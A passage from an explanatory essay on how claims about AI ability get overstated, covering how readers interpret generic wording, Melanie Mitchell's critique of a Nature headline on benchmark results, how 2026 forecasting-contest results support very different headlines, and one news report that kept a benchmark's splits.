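Laypeople read the generics 0.32 points more broadly than psychologists did and 0.48 points more broadly than biomedical researchers did. Scientists from other fields and experts in the humanities did not differ significantly from laypeople, though those groups were small. Knowledge of the field may therefore matter more than general scientific training. If this carries over to AI, a machine-learning researcher who writes "the model solves research-level mathematics" may mean something much narrower than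 a chemist or a journalist will understand. But none of the conclusions in the study were about AI, and some participants may have rated how broad a sentence sounded, not how broadly they believed it.

Chatbots may widen claims further. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the generics as more general than laypeople did. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic as the best wording for a medical finding 52% of the time, compared with 6% of the human participants. Most participants preferred "this study suggests". Someone who asks a chatbot to summarize a benchmark paper could easily get a broader claim than the paper makes.

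### "Basic tasks" in *Nature*

In 2024 *Nature* published a news story about that year's AI Index, a Stanford report on progress in AI, with the headline "AI now beats humans at basic tasks". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell criticized the headline in *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?* because the evidence came from benchmarks with names like "reading comprehension" and "visual commonsense reasoning". Mitchell argues that AI can outscore people on a benchmark named after an ability without being better than them at the ability itself.

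Mitchell gives four reasons a benchmark score can mislead. The first three are contamination, reliance on similar questions seen in training, and shortcuts, as with a system that classified skin cancers partly by whether the photograph included a ruler. The fourth is that a score may not predict a model's real-world performance the way it does a person's. The fourth matters most to readers, because a headline about AI beating humans can lead them to infer the same things about a model that they would about a person.

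The headline also made a stronger claim than the article, which said that AI systems "very nearly match or exceed human performance" on the tasks. "Basic" was an odd description of tasks that included competition-level mathematics. *Nature* did add that new benchmarks were needed, which told readers that the old ones had become too easy.

Leading AI models have since reached gold-medal level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, so the headline looks more accurate for competition mathematics than it did in 2024. The original inference was still unsound, because the benchmarks of 2024 could not show how well models would do on other tasks.

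### Four results from one forecasting season

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). Metaculus also ran a separate comparison with professional forecasters over the summer, which Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, describes. Together they support very different headlines:

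| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Metaculus Cup, open to anyone | AI systems first and second |
| Team of ten professionals against team of the ten best bots | Professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question |
| Professionals and bots ranked individually | Professionals took the top four places |
| Team of ten professionals against team of all 274 bots | Professionals ahead by 12.08 points per question |

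A newspaper could truthfully report that AI beat the humans, that the two sides tied, or that the four best forecasters were human. The *Hindustan Times* headline, "Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters", is consistent with every row of the table because of the word "some".

Readers can also misread the tie as proof that the two are equally good. Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935 for the 0.26-point lead, which implies a margin of error of about 6 points, so either side could have a moderate advantage. But the result makes a gap as large as the 20 points of spring 2025 very unlikely.

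The choice of human competitors also affects how impressive a rank looks. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one bot came 37th of 551 in the Summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, in about the top 7%. It was also 37th among the 51 entrants who had forecast more than 75% of the questions, which is well below the middle. Everyone who beat the bot was in that smaller group, and the roughly 500 entrants it outranked outside the group had answered fewer questions. The 2026 winners, however, also finished ahead of the entrants who answered most of the questions.

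Another announcement shows how a claim can get separated from its caveats. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* explains that it last collected predictions from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, in 2024 and used a statistical extrapolation for the comparison. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls a shorter version of the announcement on social media "clickbait" and complains that the caveats were deep in the thread. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute itself says the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

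### A news report that kept the splits

Some reporters publish the breakdown. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems that have no solution* gives Soohak's results separately for Challenge and Refusal, describes Mini as easier, and never combines the scores into a total. It leads with the Refusal split and includes the researchers' caveat about contest mathematics. A reader would get a fair idea of what the benchmark tests.

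Only the largest Qwen3 model, Qwen3-235B, scored below 3% on Refusal, but The Decoder reports that result for "the Qwen3 family". The 32-billion-parameter model had a pass@3 of 28%, so its average score must have been at least 9%.
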